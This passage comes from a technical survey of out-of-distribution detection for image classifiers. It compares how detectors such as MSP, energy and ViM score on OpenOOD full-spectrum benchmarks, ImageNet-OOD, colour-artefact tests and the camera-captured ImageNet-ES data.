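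Yang and colleagues also tested a score that used only low-level image statistics. Each filter in a network's first layer responds to a simple local pattern, such as an edge. They recorded the mean and standard deviation of each filter's response across the image, but not where it responded. These numbers capture properties such as contrast and the prevalence of edges, but very little about which character the image shows. They modelled the distribution of these numbers in MNIST and scored other images by their density under that model.

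Without restyled images in the test, this score reached 99.79% on the letters and averaged 99.96% on the far-OOD sets, slightly better than any of the four existing detectors. Even the letters, which have a background like MNIST's, differed enough in these statistics to give themselves away. A detector could therefore do almost perfectly on the older benchmark without telling a letter from a digit, and a high score there was no evidence that it had recognised a new class. This does not prove that energy relied on the same statistics. The fall after the researchers added restyled digits is better evidence that it depended on appearance. (The low-level score is one component of SEM, the paper's own detector.)

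MNIST is an extreme case, since its images are so uniform that training on them does little to teach a network which differences in style to ignore. The scores on OBJECTS were less extreme, with MSP averaging 71.55% on the near-OOD sets and energy 65.91%. When Zhang and colleagues later tested the same type of network against new images from the same two sources, without restyled images, MSP scored 88.03% and energy 87.58%.

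On the COVID benchmark, the energy score had an AUROC of 99.91% against handwritten digits, but only 45.23% against CIFAR-10 and 13.14% against CT scans. It ranked CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles as more familiar than chest X-rays slightly more often than not. These results are harder to interpret because the restyled group has only 375 X-rays, all from infected patients, and because Yang and colleagues give scores without restyled images only for DIGITS. The detectors might therefore have done badly on X-rays from the original source too.

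### OpenOOD v1.5

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues applied this design to larger images in OpenOOD v1.5. Its four standard benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, and the two ImageNet benchmarks also have full-spectrum versions. OpenOOD v1.5 supports about 40 methods. Some compute a score from a trained classifier, while others change how the classifier trains or give it extra images to learn from.

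The standard ImageNet-1K test has 45,000 ordinary photographs as its familiar group. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the wider ImageNet collection, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that people checked by hand. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. The full-spectrum version keeps all of these and adds three sources of restyled images to the familiar group:

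- ImageNet-C supplies the damaged photographs. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 at random from its 15 types of damage and five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 sketches, paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs of the original classes. They are ordinary pictures, and differ from the first set mainly because someone collected them separately.

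With a standard ResNet-50, near-OOD AUROC for MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. Most detectors lost more than ten points. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. Both tests used the same new-class images, so the restyled images caused the whole difference.

Those images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 in the familiar group. With the same averaging as before, MSP ranked a new-class image as less familiar than a restyled one in about 47% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. MOS did so in about 60%.

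The classifier was also less accurate on the restyled images. Its accuracy was 76.18% on the ordinary photographs and 54.35% on the whole familiar group, which implies that it labelled about 35% of the restyled images correctly. If a system refused restyled images at random, it would prevent nearly two wrong answers for every right one it lost, but the benchmark would count each refusal as a false alarm.

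Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting restyled images as familiar. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something new. And if a system declines to answer whenever its detector flags an image, flagging restyled images prevents the classifier from answering even when it could classify them correctly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network unreliable, and tests OpenOOD's detectors on that task. The second reason is somewhat weaker for this network because, at 35% accuracy, it had limited ability to handle restyled images, but the first reason doesn't depend on the classifier.

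### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors score better than those from 2022 and 2023. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard where researchers can submit results. In *COOkeD* (2025), Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues copied the leading entries and compared them with their own method. The figures below are for ImageNet-1K, and each AUROC is the mean of the near-OOD and far-OOD averages.

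| Detector | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC | Full-spectrum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63% | 66.55% | 54.35% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.64% | 63.92% | 54.35% |
| ASH | 86.95% | 73.64% | 54.35% |
| SCALE | 88.94% | 76.76% | 54.35% |
| COOkeD, with a large CLIP model | 88.48% | 75.44% | 74.33% |

ASH and SCALE both adjust the activations in the network's second-to-last layer before computing an energy score. ASH removes most of the weaker activations and strengthens the rest, whereas SCALE strengthens them all. SCALE had the highest full-spectrum score of the entries that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues copied, about ten points above MSP. Most of that lead came from detecting new classes better in general, since SCALE was already eight points ahead in the standard test. It tolerated changes of style only slightly better, losing 12 points when restyled images joined the familiar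 group, compared with 14 for MSP. CombOOD, which had the best standard score in the comparison at 92.73%, had no full-spectrum entry.

COOkeD averages the predictions of three classifiers. One is an ordinary network, and the other two use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. COOkeD scored one point below SCALE on full-spectrum AUROC, but it labelled 74% of the familiar images correctly, compared with SCALE's 54%. That difference in accuracy probably matters more to someone deploying a system. CLIP's training images came from the web and probably included many drawings and paintings, so the style of a dog sketch may be familiar to COOkeD even though it is unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet alone.

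Averages over several test sets hide large differences between them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives full-spectrum results on each set for more than 20 detectors. ASH had the highest mean AUROC on ImageNet-1K, at 76.25%. (This is higher than the figure in the table because it weights the five OOD sets equally, and three are far-OOD.) ASH scored 89.53% on Textures and 89.23% on iNaturalist, but only 54.66% on SSB-hard. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 90.29% on Textures and 43.78% on SSB-hard. In the ImageNet-200 version, 15 of 23 detectors scored below 50% on SSB-hard.

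One possible explanation is that SSB-hard comes from the same collection as the training data, so its new classes appear in ordinary ImageNet-style photographs, while many of the familiar images are now cartoons or badly blurred. A detector that responds strongly to style will rank these familiar images as less familiar than the new classes. Images in Textures look unusual and also show new classes, so the same detector can still do well on them.

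Newer networks have not removed the problem. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images, gave better detection than an ordinary supervised network in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) compared ten detectors on DINOv2, and all ten scored lower when restyled images counted as familiar. Energy fell from 80.57% to 66.54%, and the paper's own method, OCO, which was the best of the ten, fell from 87.75% to 77.40%. OCO assigns labels to several parts of an image and checks whether that combination occurred in training.

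The choice of network also changes which detectors score well. SHE, which compares an image's features with patterns stored from the training data, came third in Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum results on ResNet-50, with a mean of 74.31%. Dai and colleagues found that on DINOv2 it dropped from 81.05% to 54.39%, the worst result of the ten.

### Giving new classes the same styles

OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests add sketches and damaged photographs only to the familiar group and leave the new classes' appearance unchanged. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) criticises this design because it makes the effects of style and meaning hard to separate.

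A detector that responds only to style and cannot tell the classes apart can score below or above chance on such a benchmark, depending on how the new-class images look. Suppose half the familiar images are restyled. If all the new-class images are ordinary photographs, the detector's AUROC would be 25%, because it gets every comparison with a restyled image wrong and guesses on the rest. If all the new-class images look about as strange as the restyled ones, its AUROC would be 75%.

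Noda and colleagues therefore gave both groups the same mixture of styles. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 familiar and 500 new ones, splitting closely related classes between the two halves. Dalmatians, for example, are familiar and Great Pyrenees dogs are new. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-X, uses 25,000 ordinary photographs from each half. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, adding about 25,000 more images to each half, so a cartoon may belong to either group. The imaginary style detector would score about 50% on this test, since its errors on restyled familiar images would cancel its accidental successes on restyled new ones.

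All nine detectors in the comparison used CLIP, and all scored lower with the added styles, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. MCM, which applies a form of MSP to CLIP's match between an image and each class name, fell from 74.32% to 68.83%. NegPrompt, which also learns text prompts that describe what the familiar classes are not, fell from 80.95% to 75.14% but remained the best. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks.

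These falls are about half as large as those in OpenOOD. CLIP may well handle unusual styles better than a network trained only on ImageNet, but the design would also produce smaller falls by itself, because a detector that treats all cartoons as unfamiliar now gets credit whenever the cartoon shows a new class. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much more robust CLIP-based detectors are. Methods adapted to a few ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to lose slightly more than methods that used CLIP without further training, which suggests that even a little training can tie a detector to one style.

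### What a pooled score leaves out

The familiar group mixes ordinary photographs with restyled ones, so the AUROC depends on the share that are restyled. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC was 76% when the familiar group contained only ordinary photographs and about 47% when it contained only restyled ones. The pooled AUROC would be 73% if 10% of the group were restyled and 50% if 90% were. OpenOOD's figure is 61%, with restyled images making up 53% of the group. That share follows from the sizes of the available data sets, not from an estimate of how often a deployed system would meet restyled images.

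SCALE scored about 89% on the standard versions of both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200. On the full-spectrum versions, its score fell by 12 points for ImageNet-1K and by 24 for ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 uses a smaller network, which may explain part of the gap, but its mix of familiar images is also very different. ImageNet-R covers exactly the 200 classes in ImageNet-200, so all 30,000 of its images stay in the test, while the other familiar sets shrink to about a fifth of their size. Restyled images, most of them artwork, then make up nearly four fifths of the familiar group. Moving from the standard to the full-spectrum version of ImageNet-200 also lowers classification accuracy from 86% to 44%.

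A pooled score also doesn't show which kind of restyling lowers it. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 47% against each of the three restyled sets in ImageNet-1K, while another has 70% against ImageNet-V2, 60% against ImageNet-C and 35% against ImageNet-R. Both would have a pooled score of 47%, because ImageNet-R has three times as many images as either of the other sets. For a camera that will never see a cartoon, the second detector would be much better. Reporting a separate score for each source would show this difference. Separate scores for each level of damage in ImageNet-C would also help, because the mildest and most severe blur currently count equally. Controlled data sets such as ImageNet-OOD address a related problem by limiting how much the new classes differ in appearance.

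AUROC measures how well a detector ranks images, but a deployed system has to refuse at a particular threshold. In Guglielmo and Masana's results for ImageNet-1K, GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the network's gradients, had a slightly higher AUROC on OpenImage-O than their own method, RAS (76.85% against 75.85%). But with the threshold set to catch 95% of the new-class images, GradNorm would refuse 77% of the familiar images and RAS 53%. On SSB-hard, every detector they tested would have to refuse at least 84% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the new ones. Since these rates combine restyled images with ordinary photographs, they do not show how many of each were refused.

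## Experiments that separate appearance from meaning

Full-spectrum scores mix false alarms on restyled images with misses of new classes, so researchers use controlled experiments to try to change only appearance or only meaning. Data sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C make it fairly easy to change appearance alone, but changing meaning alone is harder because pictures of new classes usually look different as well.

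### New classes in a familiar style

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to change meaning while keeping appearance close to the training data. They drew its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K's thousand classes, so the same collection process produced both the familiar pictures and the new ones. The main difficulty was excluding pictures that showed a familiar class, which some earlier test sets had failed to do. ImageNet-O, for example, counts "pastry dough" as a new class even though ImageNet-1K already includes "dough".

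The researchers first removed every class that sits directly above or below a familiar class in the WordNet tree. They removed "frozen dessert", for instance, because some of its pictures show ice cream. They also excluded WordNet's branch for organisms because WordNet is unreliable about living things. For example, it does not place "cattle" under "herbivore". That left 5,074 candidate classes. Checking each one against all thousand familiar classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so they compared only classes with the same direct parent, such as "microwave" and "coffee maker", which left 13,831 pairs.

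Some overlaps with familiar classes don't show up in the WordNet tree. For example, nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a familiar class, but the two terms are far apart in the tree. To find these cases, the researchers looked through the 1,000 candidate images that a network placed closest to familiar ones. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

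The exclusions make the labels more trustworthy, but they also narrow the test. The list contains no animal species, whereas ImageNet-1K contains many, including more than a hundred dog breeds. ImageNet-OOD therefore provides little evidence about cases such as a wolf shown to a dog classifier, which may be the hardest kind.

### False alarms on art and sketches

This data set let Yang and colleagues compare restyled images of known classes directly with ordinary-style images of new classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. When ImageNet-R's artwork was the familiar group, all nine had an AUROC below 50%, so they usually ranked a painting of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. The same was true of ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketches of the thousand classes. MSP did best on both, with 48.0% and 46.4%.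 Energy scored 38.9% and 39.9%, and nearest neighbours scored 26.3% on the sketches. Scores on the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C ranged from 39.7% to 55.5%.

A classifier gets many sketches wrong, so some of these refusals would prevent errors. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted how often detectors refused images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set each threshold to refuse 75% of the new-class images:

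| Detector | Correct ordinary photographs refused | Correct ImageNet-R images refused | Correct ImageNet-C images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 42% | 54% |
| Energy | 19% | 61% | 67% |
| ViM | 22% | 69% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58% | 83% | 92% |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual an image's features are. MSP and energy perform almost equally on ordinary photographs, but energy refuses many more of the restyled images that the classifier labeled correctly. An engineer who chose between them using only ordinary photographs would miss this difference.

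Yang and colleagues found that energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large activations) detected artwork more readily than new classes, even at similar visual distances from the training data. They compared images at similar distances because artwork might be further from the training data than the new objects are, in which case any reasonable detector would flag it more often. They measured distance with a separate network, which had learned from a different collection of images without labels. They found each test image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, so that the images within a group were about equally far away. More distant groups were generally easier to detect.

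They then fitted a straight line to each data set's results and compared the intercepts, which are the predicted AUROCs at zero distance. For energy, the intercept was about 86% for artwork and 77% for new classes, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For MSP, they did. This is better evidence than the raw AUROCs, but it depends on the network used to measure distance. That network could place a painting and a photograph equally far from the training data because it is largely insensitive to differences in brushwork or colour that affect the classifier.

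Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich made it score as less familiar, even though the classifier still labelled it correctly. The classifier was nearly 100% confident in the original photo, and energy, ViM and ReAct each scored it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the zoom, confidence fell only to 98%, still higher than for 95% of the new-class images. But the photo now scored as more familiar than only 84% of them according to energy, and about 61% according to ViM and ReAct. One picture can't show how common this is, but neither the label nor the prediction changed, so neither could have caused the drop in familiarity.

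### Where newer detectors gained their lead

Newer detectors had scored well above MSP on earlier tests of new classes. On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from outside the ImageNet collection, ASH beat MSP's AUROC by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, with ordinary photographs as the familiar group, ViM and MSP tied at 79.8% and ASH was slightly behind. Max-Cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and the weights for each class, was the best of the nine detectors but led MSP by only 0.9 points.

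Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the newer detectors and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, and ASH tended to flag pictures that resembled text. Both kinds seemed more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD, so the newer detectors may lead MSP because they respond to these features rather than to new classes. However, the two data sets also contain different classes, and the comparison cannot rule out that OpenImage-O's are easier to recognise as new whatever their style. MSP also did best when the researchers used the detectors to find the classifier's mistakes instead of new classes.

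Another experiment used networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar to it than any other, and a detector should score about 50%. New classes from ImageNet-OOD did score about 50%. Severely blurred photographs, on the other hand, scored above 50%, as if they were unfamiliar, while severely noisy photographs and ImageNet-R's artwork tended to score below it. The structure of a convolutional network is apparently enough to make some detectors respond to blur and noise before any training. (For ViM the expected score is less clear, since it still compares each image with statistics from the training set.)

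This bias does not explain the false alarms on artwork. Untrained networks made artwork look slightly too familiar, whereas trained ones made it look much less familiar than ordinary photographs, so training must have made artwork look unfamiliar. A plausible reason is that ImageNet-1K consists mostly of photographs, and a network can learn to use their textures and lighting as well as the shapes of objects.

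### Two shifts on separate axes

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat an image's appearance and meaning as things that can change independently. They describe an image as a set of attributes, some of which determine its label, such as the shape of a bird's beak, while others can vary without changing it. In their example, a car's vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle would be a semantic shift, and nightfall would be a covariate shift. They want the system to notice nightfall as well as the bicycle, because it probably performs worse at night.

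One study measured each kind of shift separately against ordinary photographs. The new classes came from the easy and hard groups of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of OpenOOD's SSB-hard set. With a ResNet-50, the energy score detected the easy new classes with an AUROC of 80% and the hard ones with 75%. For familiar classes with a changed appearance, the AUROC was 87% on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and 68% on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs. Appearance therefore affected the score more than meaning did on ImageNet-R, but less on ImageNet-C.

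The order also reversed for birds. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the 200 species in a standard collection, then tested it on the rest and on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of other places. The new species were easier to detect than the new backgrounds, by about six points in the easy version of the test and four in the hard one.

These experiments separate the two shifts, but there is no agreed unit for comparing their sizes. A painting of a dog might be a large change in appearance, and a new species of sparrow a small change in meaning. Any finding that detectors respond "more" to appearance therefore depends on which paintings and sparrows the researchers chose. Yang and colleagues tried to supply a common unit with their matched-distance test.

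Wang and colleagues also examined where in a small network each kind of shift had its effect. They trained the network on four of CIFAR-10's ten classes and recorded the largest activation at each of four successive stages. Images from the other six classes produced nearly the same activations as familiar images in the early stages and diverged only later. House numbers produced very different activations early on, but their activations were closer to those of familiar images at the later stages. This fits the earlier suggestion that early layers helped the Mahalanobis distance detect house numbers partly because of how the images look. Early layers would not help much with new classes photographed in the usual way.

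### Small changes of appearance

Much of the evidence for false alarms comes from drawings, paintings and heavily damaged images. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested milder changes too. They wanted to detect covariate shift for uses such as spotting AI-generated images or noticing sensor drift, and they tried 14 common detectors on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Their test sets included ImageNet-V2 and GenImage, which contains pictures of ImageNet classes made by image generators.

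Every detector was close to chance, with AUROCs from 54% to 59% on ImageNet-V2 and from 50% to 61% on GenImage. The table shows some of these results beside those of Wang and colleagues, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar group in every row.

| What changed | Energy, ResNet-50 (Wang and colleagues) | Energy, transformer (Gabetni and colleagues) | Nearest neighbours, transformer (Gabetni and colleagues) |
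|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of known classes (ImageNet-V2) | – | 54% | 58% |
| Generated pictures of known classes (GenImage) | – | 53% | 60% |
| Damage (ImageNet-C) | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| Artwork (ImageNet-R) | 87% | 73% | 86% |
| New classes, easy | 80% | – | – |
| New classes, hard | 75% | – | – |

A low score can be good or bad, depending on the detector's purpose. Gabetni and colleagues count the results on ImageNet-V2 as failures because the detectors missed the shift. But for someone who wants a system to keep answering on familiar objects, the same results mean few extra refusals.

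The standard detectors did not respond to these differences, but other methods detected them. DisCoPatch, a supervised detector, reached 91% on ImageNet-V2 and 93% on GenImage. The method that Gabetni and colleagues propose averaged 98% on the two sets after learning from ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones. The standard detectors' lack of response does not necessarily mean that they recognised the objects, since a score that ignores small changes of every kind would produce the same result. Such a score would also accept new classes that look much like old ones.

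Gabetni and colleagues also measured how far groups of images separate from ordinary ImageNet photographs at each layer of the transformer, and found that new-class data sets separated more strongly than restyled ones at most layers. This seems to conflict with the claim that detectors are more sensitive to appearance than to meaning, but the new-class images may also have differed in style, because the study compared whole data sets without matching them for appearance as Yang and colleagues did. Together, the studies support a narrower claim than a general bias towards appearance. Artwork and sketches trigger many detectors more readily than new objects do, newly collected photographs hardly trigger them, and damaged images fall somewhere in between, with results that vary from one study to another.

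### Why a classifier may miss a new class

False alarms show that detectors respond to things other than meaning, but they don't explain why detectors also accept so many new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because of how classifiers learn. Training rewards a network for learning features that separate the known classes. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks might learn about size and the shape of the rear end, but training doesn't reward it for learning about fur or legs, because no car or truck has them. The network can therefore represent a dog only with the features it has learned, and if these happen to match a truck's, the dog will look like an ordinary truck.

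According to Li and colleagues, existing scores therefore measure something other than novelty. Distance scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and confidence scores measure how sure the network is about which known label to choose. A new object can have ordinary features and a confident label, while a familiar photograph can have an uncertain label if, for example, it shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, all of which are ImageNet-1K classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence scores separate ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Neither appearance nor meaning had shifted in those photographs, so ambiguity is a separate source of false alarms.

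Li and colleagues tested how much information about new classes the features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both familiar and new images. Real detectors don't have these labels for new images. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate held-out images from ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD using features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Larger networks with broader training did better, but the improvement was slow. With the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect.

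Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible error, since no detector that uses the features could recover information they lack. The term is somewhat too strong, because the oracle gives a useful estimate of what is missing rather than a strict limit. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can only divide the features with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might separate them better. It also used only the features just before the output, and earlier layers may keep details that later ones discard.

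Much of the remaining error arose because the features often differed between familiar and new images in only a few of many directions, and the Mahalanobis distance added up relevant and irrelevant directions alike. Li and colleagues used the new images to select between 32 and 256 of the main directions of variation and ignored the rest, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD were poor for detecting textures or plants, so a designer who does not know what kinds of images will turn up cannot choose the directions in advance. Le Lan and Dinh found the same difficulty with densities.

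### Dogs among cats and trucks

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs from CIFAR-10. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The dog and cat images come from the same data set and have the same size and much the same framing, so the experiment changes meaning with very little change of style.

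It is less clear that accepting the dogs was a mistake. As in the earlier example of a cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, the network may have learned "animal" rather than "cat". Yang and colleagues would have left dogs out of a test for this classifier.

That objection does not apply to another of Li and colleagues' examples, in which a small network learned to distinguish automobiles from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with about as much confidence as it had for real trucks. No broader category that separates automobiles from trucks would sensibly include dogs. Such failures also occur in larger networks and with new classes that look unfamiliar. For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the confidence scores were close to chance on a set of striped textures, even though close-ups of stripes look very different from most photographs of objects.

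The argument shows that classifiers aren't guaranteed to detect a new class, but not that they usually fail to. The same kind of network that confuses dogs with trucks when trained on two classes reaches an AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD when trained on a thousand. Separating a thousand classes probably requires so many features that some of them also distinguish new objects. Even so, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images using MSP, and the largest DINOv2 network accepted 45% using the best of four confidence-based scores.

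Li and colleagues also tried several common remedies. Broader training helped, though some of the largest gains came from networks that had already seen the supposedly new classes while training on ImageNet-21K. Another remedy was to add an "other" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

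Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, improved the detection of most new classes in tests on CIFAR-10. But it also lowered the network's accuracy on restyled images of the known classes by more than 10%, presumably because the network had learned to be unsure about anything unusual.

Bayesian methods estimate how much a network's answer could change given its limited training data. This uncertainty should be high for unfamiliar inputs, but it concerns which known label is right, and it shrinks as training data accumulate. In a test with three classes, more training data made a Bayesian detector worse at finding new classes.

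### The colour of an artefact

The studies so far change the whole image or the object in it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied marks that change only a small part of the image, such as ink on a patient's skin or a colour chart beside a mole. They tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks made from skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory parts. The classifiers had trained only on images without these marks.

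Anthony and colleagues found that most detectors did better on these marks when a mark resembled the part of the image that the classifier needs for its task, which in skin photographs is the reddish-brown lesion. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, for example, was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that an object is easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. The effect is named after the "invisible gorilla" psychology experiment, in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the game. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

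Red and black marks in real photographs might differ in more than colour, such as in size or position. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts while keeping their texture, turning red, orange and yellow ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts. This isolates the effect of colour, but it doesn't show that the colour matters because it resembles the lesion's, since reddish marks might be easier to detect for another reason.

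An X-ray experiment addresses that gap, using a classifier trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area. The researchers added small squares, each covering 1% of the image, and the Mahalanobis AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from very bright to very dark. They then darkened the heart in every image and trained new classifiers. This made dark squares easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% as the squares went from very dark to very bright. The squares were the same, so the appearance of the heart must have caused the reversal. The effect is modest and the squares are artificial, but the design separates cause from coincidence better than most in this field.

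The size of the effect depended on the type of detector. On the real skin photographs, scores that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when a mark did not resemble a lesion, while those that use its final layers lost 1.5 points. Only one of the 40 detectors, which measures how well an image generator can reconstruct the picture, showed no loss on any of the three skin benchmarks. The largest losses on factory parts were on metal nuts, where the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 71% to 37%, but that test had only 16 images with ink.

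Anthony and colleagues trace the losses to how distance scores treat variation. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary more, so a deviation of 10 adds 100 to the score where the variance is 1, but only 1 where it is 100. In the skin classifier, the directions that best distinguished the colours of marks tended to be those in which the training images varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A large change in colour could therefore add very little to the score.

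Most of these marks are covariate shifts, since ink beside a mole does not change its diagnosis. Only the ink on factory parts counts as a new class, because there it is a new kind of defect. A detector that accepts a mole with black ink is therefore correct by the full-spectrum definition. But the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink, and the detectors tended to miss both kinds of mark.

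The researchers tried two ways to reduce the effect. Randomly varying the colours of the training images helped some detectors and harmed others, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of a mark worked better. They found these directions using the colour charts, but removing them also narrowed the gap between red and dark ink for several distance scores. The directions therefore carried over from one kind of mark to another, unlike those that Li and colleagues chose for new objects, which did not carry over to textures or plants. However, a designer would still need examples of marks in different colours to find the directions.

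## Evidence from cameras, medical scanners and deployed systems

The blurred and noisy pictures in ImageNet-C are clear photographs that were later degraded by software. A real camera can lose detail before the image is saved. If the shutter stays open too long, bright parts of the scene saturate the sensor and their detail is never recorded. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, therefore varied the light and the camera instead of editing image files. Their data set, ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor"), consists of photographs they took of existing photographs.

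A large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps were set up in a room with no outside light. The screen showed 2,000 pictures, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes, and the camera photographed each one repeatedly with the lamps on and off. Some shots used auto exposure, and the others used fixed combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light). The full collection has 202,000 images. The test set covers half of the pictures and includes 27 manual combinations for each state of the lamps. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on the test set.

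| Classifier | Original pictures | Auto exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Auto exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, and the two smaller networks did worse with it than with an average manual setting. ResNet-50 did best on some images that were so bright a person would struggle to see what they showed, and worst on some that were easy to make out. How strange a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier can label it correctly.

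Training on digitally distorted images did not improve accuracy on physically distorted ones. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with two strong methods of digital distortion, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 49.6% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. Replacing half of the training images with real captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8%.

### Which captures count as familiar

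Every image in ImageNet-ES shows a known class, so all of them would count as familiar in a full-spectrum benchmark. Baek and colleagues found that detectors' scores for these images spread across the whole range between the scores for ordinary photographs and those for pictures of textures, so no threshold could keep them together as a single group. Some of this spread is appropriate, because some captures are nearly perfect and in others the object is no longer visible at all.

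They therefore used a different rule, proposed by Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao in 2023, which counts a capture as familiar if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD otherwise. For known classes, this amounts to failure detection. It also means that whether an image counts as familiar or OOD depends on the network. Under auto exposure, the largest DINOv2 classified 84% of the captures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 32% correctly, so at least half of the images would be familiar for one and OOD for the other.

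Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on EfficientNet-B0 under this rule. MSP and ODIN, a refinement of MSP, gave higher familiarity scores to camera settings where the classifier was more accurate. The link was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM. ViM's familiarity scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many of the images that the classifier was most likely to get wrong. This is possibly because a nearly black or nearly white frame activates few features, leaving little for ViM to detect as unusual. The ranking changed on five sets of new classes, where ViM did best.

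MSP has an advantage in this comparison because a classifier's confidence is a natural predictor of its mistakes, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed MSP partly for that purpose. The result agrees with the ImageNet-OOD experiments, where MSP was also the best at finding errors. Detection of new classes had improved, but this had not improved results on badly exposed pictures of known classes.

### Retaking the picture

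The last column of the table suggests that, before refusing an image, a system could retake it with a different exposure. EfficientNet-B0 with the best manual setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP has about 120 times as many parameters.

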